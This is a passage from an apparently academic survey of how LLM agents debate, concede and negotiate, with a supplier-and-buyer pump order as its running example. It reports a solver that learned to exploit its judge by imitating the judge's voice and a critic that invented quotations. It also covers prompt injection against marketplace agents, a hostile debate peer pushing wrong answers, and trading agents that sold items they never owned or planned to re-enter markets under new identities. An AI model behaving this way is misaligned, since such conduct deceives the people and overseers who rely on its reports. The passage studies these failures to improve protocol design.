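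When the form lacks a field, the buyer's agent can also infer less from a supplier's silence. If the form asks only about laboratory tests, honest and dishonest suppliers will both leave out the other customer's complaint, so the agent learns nothing from the omission.

A buyer could keep some flexibility by accepting free text alongside the form. Its agent would see only the structured fields, while a person would read any explanation and could reopen the decision. This arrangement makes sense for a large order, but a company that negotiates thousands of contracts through agents would have too many explanations to read. An honest supplier with a good excuse for the failed test might wait days for an answer, while one that entered a forged pass would get its order immediately. A later section covers software that checks bargaining messages before delivery.

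## Persuasion and conformity when language models debate

Many dialogue rules assume a listener that concedes only when it runs out of good objections. In Caminada and Podlaszewski's game, for example, the opponent concedes only when its own commitments force it to. A language model may also give in because other agents disagree with it, or because someone asks it to reconsider.

Researchers have studied this in two settings, peer debate and judged debate. In peer debate, several agents read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge. A buyer could use it by having three of its own agents review the pumps together. For judged debate, described earlier, the buyer could have a critic answer the supplier's agent in front of the agent that places the order.

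### Talking compared with voting

Peer debate between agents is useful only if it does better than a simple vote. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the two using three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). They formed ten groups of three agents, some from one model and some mixed. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading the others' answers and reasons. The majority's answer counted as the group's. The questions tested common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

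Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and subject, including all ten groups on common sense. Many of the differences were small, but the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. In mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

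Wynn and colleagues then told the agents to maximise their total payoff, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they increased. The payoff was only described in the prompt, so the experiment did not test the effect of training with a real reward.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, got better results with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, agents must work out which characters are knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The agents argued about one character at a time and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 77% in puzzles with four characters, and from 23% to 45% in puzzles with eight.

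Majorities still strongly influenced agents. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When agents began in an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the correct answer in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. These corrections were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

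Wu and colleagues also had another model rate how sound the arguments were. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. Models can therefore respond to good reasons, at least in puzzles where each step is either valid or not. But the comparison didn't include agents that reconsidered the puzzles alone, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thinking.

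### Changing an answer without hearing an argument

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of reconsidering an answer. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. They disagreed on 1,040 of the questions included in the analysis, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

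In 37% of the pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. An observer who saw only a debate would probably have attributed many of these changes to persuasion. In 29.3% of the remaining pairs, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning. In a further 487 pairs, the agent switched only when it also saw the reasoning.

| What moved the agent | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
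|---|---|---|---|
| The other agents' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Their reasoning, after the answers alone had failed | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The agents in the second row changed their answers only when given reasons, not bare claims, which is what dialogue rules are meant to achieve. Yet slightly more of them switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

Exchanging reasoning did not make the group's vote more accurate either. The vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, but the exchange used 57% more text.

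Hao and colleagues also tested how the presentation of a wrong answer affects whether models adopt it. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and gave three models the same messages from a single peer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
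| The answer and an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and general remarks that do not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Insisting on the answer made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but it worked on Qwen3-Plus. Plausible wrong reasoning worked best on all three models, though these messages were also longer. Rules that make a speaker support its claims can therefore make a false claim about the pumps more convincing if the buyer's agent doesn't check the reasons it receives.

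An agent that gives in to the majority may still retain its original reasoning. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal states on questions that require an intermediate fact. When an agent stated the majority's answer, its internal state still represented the fact behind its own original answer. This does not establish that the agent believed that fact, but it suggests that a commitment store, which would contain only the concession, can be a poor record of what the agent has worked out.

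### One hostile agent in the group

The supplier might corrupt one of the buyer's three reviewing agents, for example by prompt injection. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm such an agent can do. In the main test, two honest agents running Llama 3.1 70B discussed difficult mathematics problems with a third agent for five rounds. The third agent ran either the same Llama model or gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the third agent was hostile, its prompt told it to commit to a plausible wrong answer, support it briefly and show no doubt.

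The middle columns of the table cover the first round of revisions. I calculated the hostile agent's two figures in those columns from the reported rates.

| Third agent | Honest agents changed to a right answer | Honest agents changed to a wrong answer | Honest agents' accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another honest Llama | 1.3% | 11.0% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 27.3% | 14.8% | 71% |
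| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 4.4% | 39.8% | 22% |

Nilayam and colleagues focus on a different figure, the share of all changes that ended in a wrong answer. It was 89% with the third Llama, 35% with the honest outsider and 90% with the hostile one. The hostile agent looks hardly more damaging than another Llama by this measure, which leaves out how often the honest agents changed their answers. They did so more than three times as often when the hostile agent was present.

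Whether a buyer should let in an outside agent that might be hostile depends on the measure used. Judged by the share of harmful changes, the outsider is worth adding unless the probability that it is hostile exceeds about 98%. Judged by final accuracy, an honest outsider adds 29 percentage points and a hostile one subtracts 20, so the limit is 29/(29 + 20) ≈ 59%. The limit should be lower still if attackers concentrate on the most expensive orders.

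Including a different honest model can limit the damage done by a hostile agent. Nilayam and colleagues looked at problems that all the honest agents had initially solved, and counted how often at least one honest agent no longer had the right answer by the end of the debate. This happened on 13.6% of the problems with three honest Llamas and on 30.8% when one of the three was hostile. When an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas, the figure fell to 6.1%. Some of this fall may be because the honest agents counted now included gpt-oss-120b, which may be harder to mislead.

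The damage also depends on the agents under attack. With GPT-4.1 on the same problems, a hostile copy raised the figure only from 8.7% to 9.1%. But these attacks were fairly basic, since the hostile agent worked alone and did not adapt its methods from one problem to the next. An honest agent could also check its mathematics, whereas the buyer's agents could not check a false statement about a test report they had never seen.

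### When a judge decides

A judge doesn't have to reach agreement with the debaters, which removes one source of pressure. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success with judged debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The debaters had read it, and a program marked any quotation that matched the text. For comparison, the study also tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for one of the answers, right or wrong, while the judge asked questions.

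| Help for the judge | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and selecting the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, where an equally skilled and informed opponent could reply, and less accurate in consultancy, where there was no opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) extended the debate result to models trained by debating, using questions from the same collection.

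The original pump case resembles consultancy because only the supplier's agent knows about all three reports, and nobody else in the conversation can quote the one it left out.

Later experiments also found that debate helps human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half began with a false view of their topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Consultancy brought no improvement.

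Debate affected model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Conformity appeared again when several judges had to agree. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and used prompts to give some of them true beliefs about the topic and others false ones. When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge panels that were free to disagree, minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with a false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and adopted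 it 25.8% of the time. The beliefs came from the prompt, so a judge that held on to a false one may have been following instructions.

Discussion after a debate did not help people either. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. A vote without discussion was right 62.5% of the time.

### Judges that check and judges that summarise

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge gave better verdicts after hearing a debate than after hearing only the proposer, and accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

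In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once a critic was present, summarising the critic's disagreement as testimony. Five pairings are too few to confirm that these differences explain the results, but the explanation fits the pump case. A critic's warning that both passes came from a faulty rig helps only if the ordering agent looks up the rig's calibration record.

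Weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together. For the weakest judges, this beat debate by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. A supplier's agent that is hiding a failed test has little reason to cooperate.

### What debaters learn when winning pays

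Most of these debaters only followed prompts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with approval from a weaker judge model as its reward. Without an opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge's voice. By 30% of the way through training, it did so about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

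Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which won whatever share of the judges' votes the solver lost. This kept the judges' verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then held up.

The critic also found ways to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A 150-word limit, with a penalty for exceeding it, solved this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the stronger judge.

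One of the critic's prompts instructed it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. With this prompt, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic prompted to attack. The instruction to be honest had no lasting effect because the critic was rewarded for winning. The word limit did work, because breaking it reduced the reward. A market operator that wants agents to follow dialogue rules should therefore expect penalties to work better than prompt wording.

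### Rules on when to concede

Agents can thus fail by giving in too easily or by never giving in. Giving in too easily is more dangerous for the buyer's agent, because under the rules of pure persuasion its concession ends the dispute in the supplier's favour, whatever its reason for conceding.

*Free-MAD* (2025) uses a prompt that restricts when agents may change their answers. An agent must identify the exact errors in the other agents' reasoning and explain any error of its own before it revises its answer. It may not rely on the majority, and it must keep its answer if it can't tell whether the others are right.

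A referee could enforce part of this rule by rejecting any concession that doesn't name an argument on the record. But it could not tell whether that argument had changed the agent's answer, since a model that gives in to pressure can easily produce a reason. The rule also offers little protection against plausible but wrong reasoning, because an agent persuaded by it will sincerely report an error in its own work.

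An agent that ignores the majority also loses useful information. In a further test by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy was 14.0% when one of four peers had the right answer, 61.2% when two had it and 89.2% when three did. Agreement among independent agents is evidence that their answer is right. If three of the agents work for the supplier, however, their agreement should count for little more than one agent's opinion. A protocol could count opinions by principal rather than by agent, which would at least stop the supplier from gaining influence by adding agents.

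Hao and colleagues also ran the closest test of a concession rule. They told agents to think independently in the fifth of cases where a switch seemed most likely. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. They then used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone. Among the selected agents most at risk of a harmful switch, an instruction of this kind raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Resisting persuasion is useful if the agent is right, but a rule about conceding cannot establish whether it is. That would require an outside check, such as the laboratory's list of tests.

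Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping an answer they can no longer defend, which calls for a rule that forces them to concede. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents changed their answers in only about 4% to 5% of turns. When the two agents came from different model families and one strongly agreed with the other's criticism, it still kept its answer 45% of the time. This can be reasonable, since a valid criticism may not affect the conclusion, but it can also be evasion.

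*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) has a rule for such cases. When an adjudicator upholds a criticism, the losing agent must add it to its own record as an argument against its position. The agent may not mark the criticism as fully answered until it later develops a proper defence. In the pump example, this would prevent the supplier's agent from admitting that the rig was faulty and then carrying on as if nothing had changed. The rule would still depend on the adjudicator judging the criticism correctly.

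The buyer can avoid concessions among its own reviewing agents by having each one record its answer before it sees the others' and then taking a vote. This protects a reviewer with a good objection from pressure to agree. The vote won't reveal the failed test, though, and if all three reviewers have seen only the two passing results, they will probably all vote to accept the pumps.

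## Negotiation between agents with private information

Even if the buyer's reviewing agents vote to accept the pumps, the buyer's side still has to agree on a price with the supplier's agent. The rules for persuasion are much less useful here, because evidence can't settle what the price should be. The supplier wants a higher price than the buyer does, and neither knows the other's limit (the lowest price the supplier would take and the highest the buyer would pay).

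Either side can profit from strategic misreporting, which means hiding or falsifying private information to get a better outcome from a procedure. Economists also call this manipulation. If the supplier's real limit is $30,000, its agent would be lying if it claimed that it couldn't go below $45,000. But the agent can ask for $45,000 without lying. An offer isn't a claim about the supplier's costs, so a rule against insincere or unsupported claims doesn't apply to it.

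### No bargaining rules get every worthwhile deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. They make the following assumptions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, here the whole batch, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other.
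- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The intervals overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a sale makes sense.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider pays the parties to trade.

A procedure is efficient if it produces a sale whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, and only then. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient procedure makes honest reporting an equilibrium, meaning that each side does best by being honest if it expects the other to be honest. Honest equilibrium is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. By the revelation principle, the result also covers every equilibrium of every other bargaining game, regardless of the number of rounds or the rules about what the agents may say. The only way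 to avoid this result is to change the assumptions, for example by having an auditor reveal the supplier's costs.

Getting both sides to report honestly costs money. Let v be the buyer's value and c the supplier's cost. A market operator could remove the incentive to misreport by charging the buyer c and paying the supplier v whenever v is greater than c, since neither side's report would then affect its own price. But the operator would pay out v − c more than it collected on every sale. If v and c are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can have a smaller one. The average gain from trade is also 1/6, so the subsidy would equal the entire gain.

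The assumption about intervals matters because if the supplier's cost could only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 would lead to every worthwhile sale and no others.

### Splitting the difference

A simple game from Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* shows how much the parties lose. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, there is no sale.

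Suppose again that v and c lie between 0 and 1, this time in units of $100,000. In one equilibrium, the supplier asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. The supplier's formula follows from weighing two effects of a slightly higher asking price s:

1. The supplier gets half of the increase on every sale that still goes through. The buyer's offers are spread evenly up to 3/4, so this benefit is proportional to (3/4 − s)/2.
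2. The supplier loses the sales in which the buyer's offer only just matched s. Each was worth s − c.

The two effects balance at the best asking price, so (3/4 − s)/2 = s − c, which gives s = 2c/3 + 1/4. The same reasoning gives the buyer's formula.

If the pumps cost the supplier $30,000 and are worth $70,000 to the buyer, the supplier's agent asks for $45,000, the buyer's agent offers $55,000, and they trade at $50,000. If the pumps are worth only $50,000 to the buyer, its agent offers about $41,700, which is less than the supplier's agent asks. There is no sale, even though a deal would have created a gain of $20,000.

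With these strategies, the two sides trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A gain of size g = v − c has density 1 − g, so the average gain they achieve is

∫ g(1 − g) dg from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

In this equilibrium, the buyer and seller achieve about 84% of the possible average gain of 1/6. They miss 7/16 (about 44%) of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other procedure meeting their conditions has a higher average gain. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the gains, and their bids were broadly consistent with this equilibrium.

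A designer can get rid of the misreporting, but not the loss:

| Procedure | When the parties trade | Share of possible gains | Is honesty the best strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the difference between sealed prices | v − c is at least 1/4 | 84% | No |
| Report v and c to a program, which sets the price at (v + c + 1/2)/3 | v − c is at least 1/4 | 84% | Yes, if the other side is honest |
| Accept or refuse a fixed price of 1/2 | v is above 1/2 and c is below it | 75% | Yes, whatever the other side does |
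| Charge the buyer c and pay the supplier v | v is greater than c | 100%, before the subsidy | Yes, whatever the other side does |

The program in the second row exaggerates for both sides, so neither has a reason to do it itself. But both would have to trust the program with their limits and share expectations about v and c. A fixed price doesn't require that trust, though somebody has to choose it well. McAfee (2007) shows in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can preserve at least half the possible gains if the median buyer values the object at more than it costs the median seller.

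The theorem also does not apply to some markets. According to Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. An earlier version of the paper cites several proofs that trade comes close to full efficiency when there are many buyers and sellers. A company placing one of thousands of small orders is probably not very averse to risk, so competition between suppliers seems the more practical way to approach efficiency.

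### Arguing about a rejected offer

The theorem assumes that each side knows what the deal is worth to it. The buyer's agent doesn't fully know this, because the value of the pumps depends on how long they last, which the supplier's agent knows more about. This part of the bargaining concerns facts, so the rules for persuasion still apply.

*A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, by van Veenen and Prakken, embeds persuasion dialogues in negotiation. Agents bargain by requesting, offering, accepting, rejecting and withdrawing, and can use a further move, "why-reject", to ask the other side to explain a rejection. The other side answers by claiming that the offer is unacceptable, which opens a persuasion dialogue under Prakken's rules. Agents may not make a bargaining move while a persuasion move is still legal, and every offer must be consistent with both sides' current commitments.

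In one example, Olga offers Paul a Peugeot for 10,000 and he rejects it. When she asks why, he says that he doesn't want a French car because French cars are unsafe, and he cites a car magazine. Olga replies that the magazine is German and that German magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul answers that this magazine has a very high reputation, but he can't support that when Olga challenges it, so he retracts his objection. Olga may now offer him another French car. If she had accepted his objection, the rules would have barred her from doing so.

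Explanations can save time. Van Veenen and Prakken prove that allowing persuasion never increases the maximum number of bargaining moves before a given deal, and sometimes reduces it. However, this count excludes the persuasion moves, and the persuasion may never end. A supplier's agent could keep challenging premises to delay the bargaining while the buyer runs short of pumps.

The protocol has a public semantics, so it checks offers only against what the agents have said, which lets an agent bluff about price. Suppose the buyer's agent can pay up to $48,000 but rejects an offer of $50,000 by claiming that its budget is $42,000. The supplier's agent can challenge this claim, but the buyer's agent can cite an internal document that no outsider can verify. As long as the commitment stands, the supplier's agent may not offer any price above $42,000, so the protocol enforces the bluff. This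 can also hurt the buyer, because its agent's counteroffers must fit the same commitment. If the supplier can't go below $45,000, the bluff may prevent a deal that both sides would have accepted.

### Checking messages before delivery

Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that enforces bargaining rules as constraints on the messages between A2A agents. For example, an offer must state its turn number, the proposed division and the deadline. The turn number must follow the previous one, the deadline may not change, and an agent may not worsen its own position twice in a row without giving a reason code.

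A checker sits between the agents and logs everything. If a message breaks a firm rule, the checker returns it to the sender. If a message only looks like a mistake, the checker attaches a note and delivers it.

The experiment used a bargaining task with a known best outcome. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other values A at 1 and B at 2. Giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400 in total, and splitting both goods evenly is worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations. The efficiency column counts failed negotiations as zero, but the last column includes only successful ones.

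| Model | Rules | Agreement | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 90.0% | 67.8% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules, no checker | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | None | 93.3% | 71.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules, no checker | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Rules and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

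Most of the improvement came from the rules. The checker raised average efficiency by 2.4 points for one model and lowered it by 0.7 for the other, but it made the results more consistent for both. Even with the checker, Llama 3.1 8B did only slightly better than an even split. The rules' effect on that model's agreement rate was also smaller than recorded. Albayaydh and Zhao read its three negotiations without rules that had been recorded as failures and found that two had ended in agreements that their software had missed, so the true agreement rate without rules was about 97%.

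Agreement rates can also mislead because a deal may be worth little to the parties. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents bargain on behalf of countries over tariffs and shares of trade, and a program checks the signed terms before they take effect. A model that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index of economic health. An agent that learned from the results of its earlier deals scored 68.8.

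### Bidding truthfully when it pays

The other main test by Albayaydh and Zhao was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is the best strategy, whatever the others bid. A bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they would pay, so bidding too low risks losing a good purchase and bidding too high risks paying more than the object is worth to them.

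Three agents valued the object at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. With Llama 4 Scout, it bid 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it bid its true value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

This looks more like imprecision than scheming. The second model's bids averaged less than 1 below the true value, and any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the other bidders were truthful. But a strategy-proof auction evidently doesn't guarantee truthful bids from a language model. An operator who looked only at who won would have seen no difference between the two models.

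The checker could not have distinguished an honest bidder from a dishonest one either, since both can send the same legal message, as they can under the dialogue rules. Under the auction rules, each bidder first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its bid, and the checker later confirms that the revealed bid matches. This stops a bidder from changing its bid after submitting the fingerprint, but the checker doesn't compare the bid with what the object is worth to the bidder.

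In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 attempts before the researchers ran out of computing quota. The prompts were also the same with and without the rules, so the task could not have shown whether the rules made a difference. The evidence for the checker therefore comes from one bargaining task and two models that were far weaker than the best available in late 2026.

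### Contracts that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a much larger study, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 9,840 negotiations, a buyer and a seller bargained over an order quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 and sold for 60 in shops. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40.

In the main set of negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the highest possible joint profit. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. The weakest model from each company accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompt told agents to reject such contracts. The middle models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest models never did.

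A buyer can guard against this without the supplier's cooperation by having a program calculate a contract's expected profit before the buyer's agent may accept it. The program still needs correct inputs. If the agent wrongly believes that the pumps will last five years, a contract that loses money can pass the check.

How the agents divided the profit depended on which company made the model. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Allowing only numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but shifted profit towards the seller with Google's two stronger models. A rule that bans free text may therefore favour one side.

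Patience had the largest influence on how the agents divided the value of a deal. Each prompt stated how much value the deal lost for each side with every round of delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's design produced. Liang and Xu point out that a company can raise its profit by giving its agent a level of patience that differs from its own. In the experiment, the agents received each other's patience as a fact. In a real negotiation, a supplier that urgently needs cash could have its agent claim that it can wait for months, which is another form of strategic misreporting.

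### Remembering who blocked the last deal

Agents that deal with one another repeatedly can learn whom to believe. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in series of 20 negotiations between the same five parties. Each negotiation covered a new project with five issues, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and disguised its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every project had at least one deal that would have satisfied the four honest parties.

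After each negotiation, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness, and only these scores carried over to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing the scores, including one that let each model choose its own criteria. Some agents received only the scores, and others also received instructions for using them in proposals and votes.

By the fifth negotiation with two tough and two accommodating honest parties, the agents gave the obstructive party the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments, whichever method they used. Where the agents produced real scores, each model chose its own criteria. Identifying the obstructive party did not significantly increase agreement unless the agents also received the instructions. The table shows agreement rates with one tough and three accommodating honest parties.

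| What the agents received | Grok-4.1-Fast | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Real scores | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Real scores and instructions | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Identical scores for everyone, and instructions | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Random scores and instructions | 55.5% | 33.5% |

Grok's gain of 23 points was the largest in the study. The last two rows suggest that the instructions mainly help when the scores contain real information. In a further test in this setting, Grok agents received instructions along with scores that other Grok agents had formed without instructions. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points compared with when agents received the same kind of scores alone, so the improvement came mostly from using the scores better.

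Gemini benefited less, and none of the trust methods changed its agreement rate significantly when both parties were tough. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because other models either agreed almost every time without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

Deals failed partly because honest agents rejected acceptable proposals from parties they trusted, hoping for something better, while the obstructive party also voted no. Telling agents to give weight to trust makes this less likely. But it might also help a supplier that behaves well until a large order comes along and then cheats. The experiment didn't test this because the hostile party had the same goal throughout.

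Reputation also depends on stable identities. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated shops where buyers had only reputation to go on, and probed sellers' reasoning for plans to exploit the system, which nobody had told them to do. The detection rate was 63.4% for plans to re-enter the market under a new identity and 43.4% for plans to exploit the early period before buyers had much feedback. These figures measure intentions, so they don't establish how often the sellers would have acted on them.

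### Which tactics work in a marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested several forms of manipulation in a simulated market where customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and deal with the businesses' agents. Some businesses put false credentials, invented customer reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others used prompt injection, either instructing customers' agents to always choose their business or, in a stronger version, announcing an emergency and ordering the agents not to contact competitors.

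| Customer's model | False credentials, reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version had some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Increased payments to the manipulator | Often diverted all payments to the manipulator |
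| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | False credentials and reviews worked particularly well | Often diverted all payments to the manipulator |

Every model, including those that resisted these tactics, strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time. A supplier could exploit this by answering quickly, without saying anything false. A market rule could remove the advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together, as in a sealed-bid auction.

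Giving the agents more choice did not help either. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses.

The agents themselves could cheat in a later experiment. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, each buying and selling for a user. After 30 simulated days, they had one of five models run 20 of the agents for another week, under one of three sets of instructions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

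All five tried to promise the same item to several buyers even under ordinary instructions, and did so more often when they had sales targets and deadlines. Wang and colleagues also counted the sales that went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. These made up 15.4% of the agreed sales under ordinary instructions and 33.4% when agents were told to exploit other traders. With GPT-5.4, the share reached 55.5%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from items the sellers had never owned.

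*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found large differences between model families and between agents in different market roles. A buyer therefore can't assume that a tactic will fail against one model because it failed against another, or that a model that buys sensibly will also sell honestly.

Some of the cheating in BazaarBench would be easy to stop. The market's records show when a seller has promised the same item to two buyers, and software could prevent this by reserving an item as soon as its seller accepts an offer. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out reservations because people in real second-hand markets often arrange sales by message. Sellers who overstate an item's condition are harder to catch. The simulation keeps a true record of every item, but a real market would have to inspect the goods.

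Payment rules can make the seller's payment depend on such an inspection. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, under which both agents sign the terms and a neutral account holds the payment and whatever the seller delivers. An evaluator agent then compares the delivery with the terms, and the seller gets paid only if the delivery meets them. For the pumps, the evaluator could be an agent acting for the testing laboratory, and the signed terms could require every test report on the batch. The buyer would then have some protection even if its agent had believed a false claim. But the supplier would have an obvious reason to target the evaluator, because corrupting it would remove the need to deceive the buyer's agent.
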